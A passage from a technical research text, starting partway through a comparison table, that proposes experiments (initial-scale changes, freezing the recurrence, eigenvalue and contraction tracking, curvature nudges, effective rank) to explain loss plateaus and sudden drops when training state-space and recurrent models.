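| Shrink the starting input and output weights, with decay unchanged | Longer plateau, by a logarithm or a power of the scale | No general prediction | Little change after the partial solution |
| Freeze the recurrence at its starting values | Jump remains if the saddle is in the other weights | Jump disappears if it needs a change in the recurrence | Jump remains possible, but later |
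| Track eigenvalues and contraction | No crossing needed | A change in stability or in the number of attractors at the jump | No crossing needed |
| Measure gradient and curvature on the plateau | A point of zero gradient nearby, with negative curvature along the escape direction | Neither needed | A small but persistent slope, possibly with negative curvature |
| Measure effective rank | A new direction in the weights at each drop, for modes of rank one | Sensitivity concentrated in one or two directions near the jump | No fixed pattern |

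The test of initial scale should include runs with plain gradient descent, because Adam can hide the effect of small gradients. It should also change the input and output weights separately from the decay factors, because otherwise a weaker signal from distant time steps could explain a longer plateau. The predictions about waiting times apply only if normalisation doesn't undo the change in scale.

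The freezing test needs two versions. If a model with its recurrence frozen at the starting values has the same jump at the same time, learning in the recurrence didn't cause it. If freezing the recurrence at its final values removes the plateau, learning the recurrence was the bottleneck, as learning attention was in Gopalani and Hu's work. Either a saddle in the recurrent weights or a decay rate that changes slowly at first could produce that second result, so the curvature measurement is also needed to tell them apart.

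Studies of nonlinear networks show how to track eigenvalues during training. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) followed networks as they learned to imitate random processes with hidden states. The networks began with a single fixed point, passed through an unstable period and ended with sustained oscillations. The share of unstable eigenvalues rose sharply around the transition. This share should not rise in a contracting SSM.

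One can check contraction directly using checkpoints from before, during and after the jump. Each checkpoint processes the same inputs from two different initial hidden states, and if the model is contracting, the distance between the hidden states shrinks towards zero. The LRU's parametrisation makes this result almost certain, so the check is more informative for S4 with unconstrained eigenvalues and for models that generate their own inputs. For models that generate their own inputs, the test must include the feedback loop.

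Measuring curvature does not show whether saddle escape sets the length of the plateau, so a causal test is also needed. Starting from a checkpoint saved on the plateau, one can minimise the size of the gradient to check whether a saddle is nearby. One can then move the weights slightly along the saddle's direction of steepest negative curvature, choosing the sign that matches the later course of training. If saddle escape sets the length of the plateau, this nudge should bring the drop in loss forward much more than a random nudge of the same size. In the model of Tong and colleagues, a nudge that weakens the decay should also bring the drop forward. The nudge alone therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts, and the search for a nearby point of zero gradient is essential.

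Effective rank is useful only alongside these measurements. Mainali and Teixeira applied related measures to nonlinear transformers to look for separate stages of learning. But Schuessler and colleagues found that low-rank growth can occur without a saddle. The state's sensitivity to the weights can also collapse to one direction near a bifurcation. An experiment should therefore report the rank of the weight changes separately from the rank of this sensitivity.
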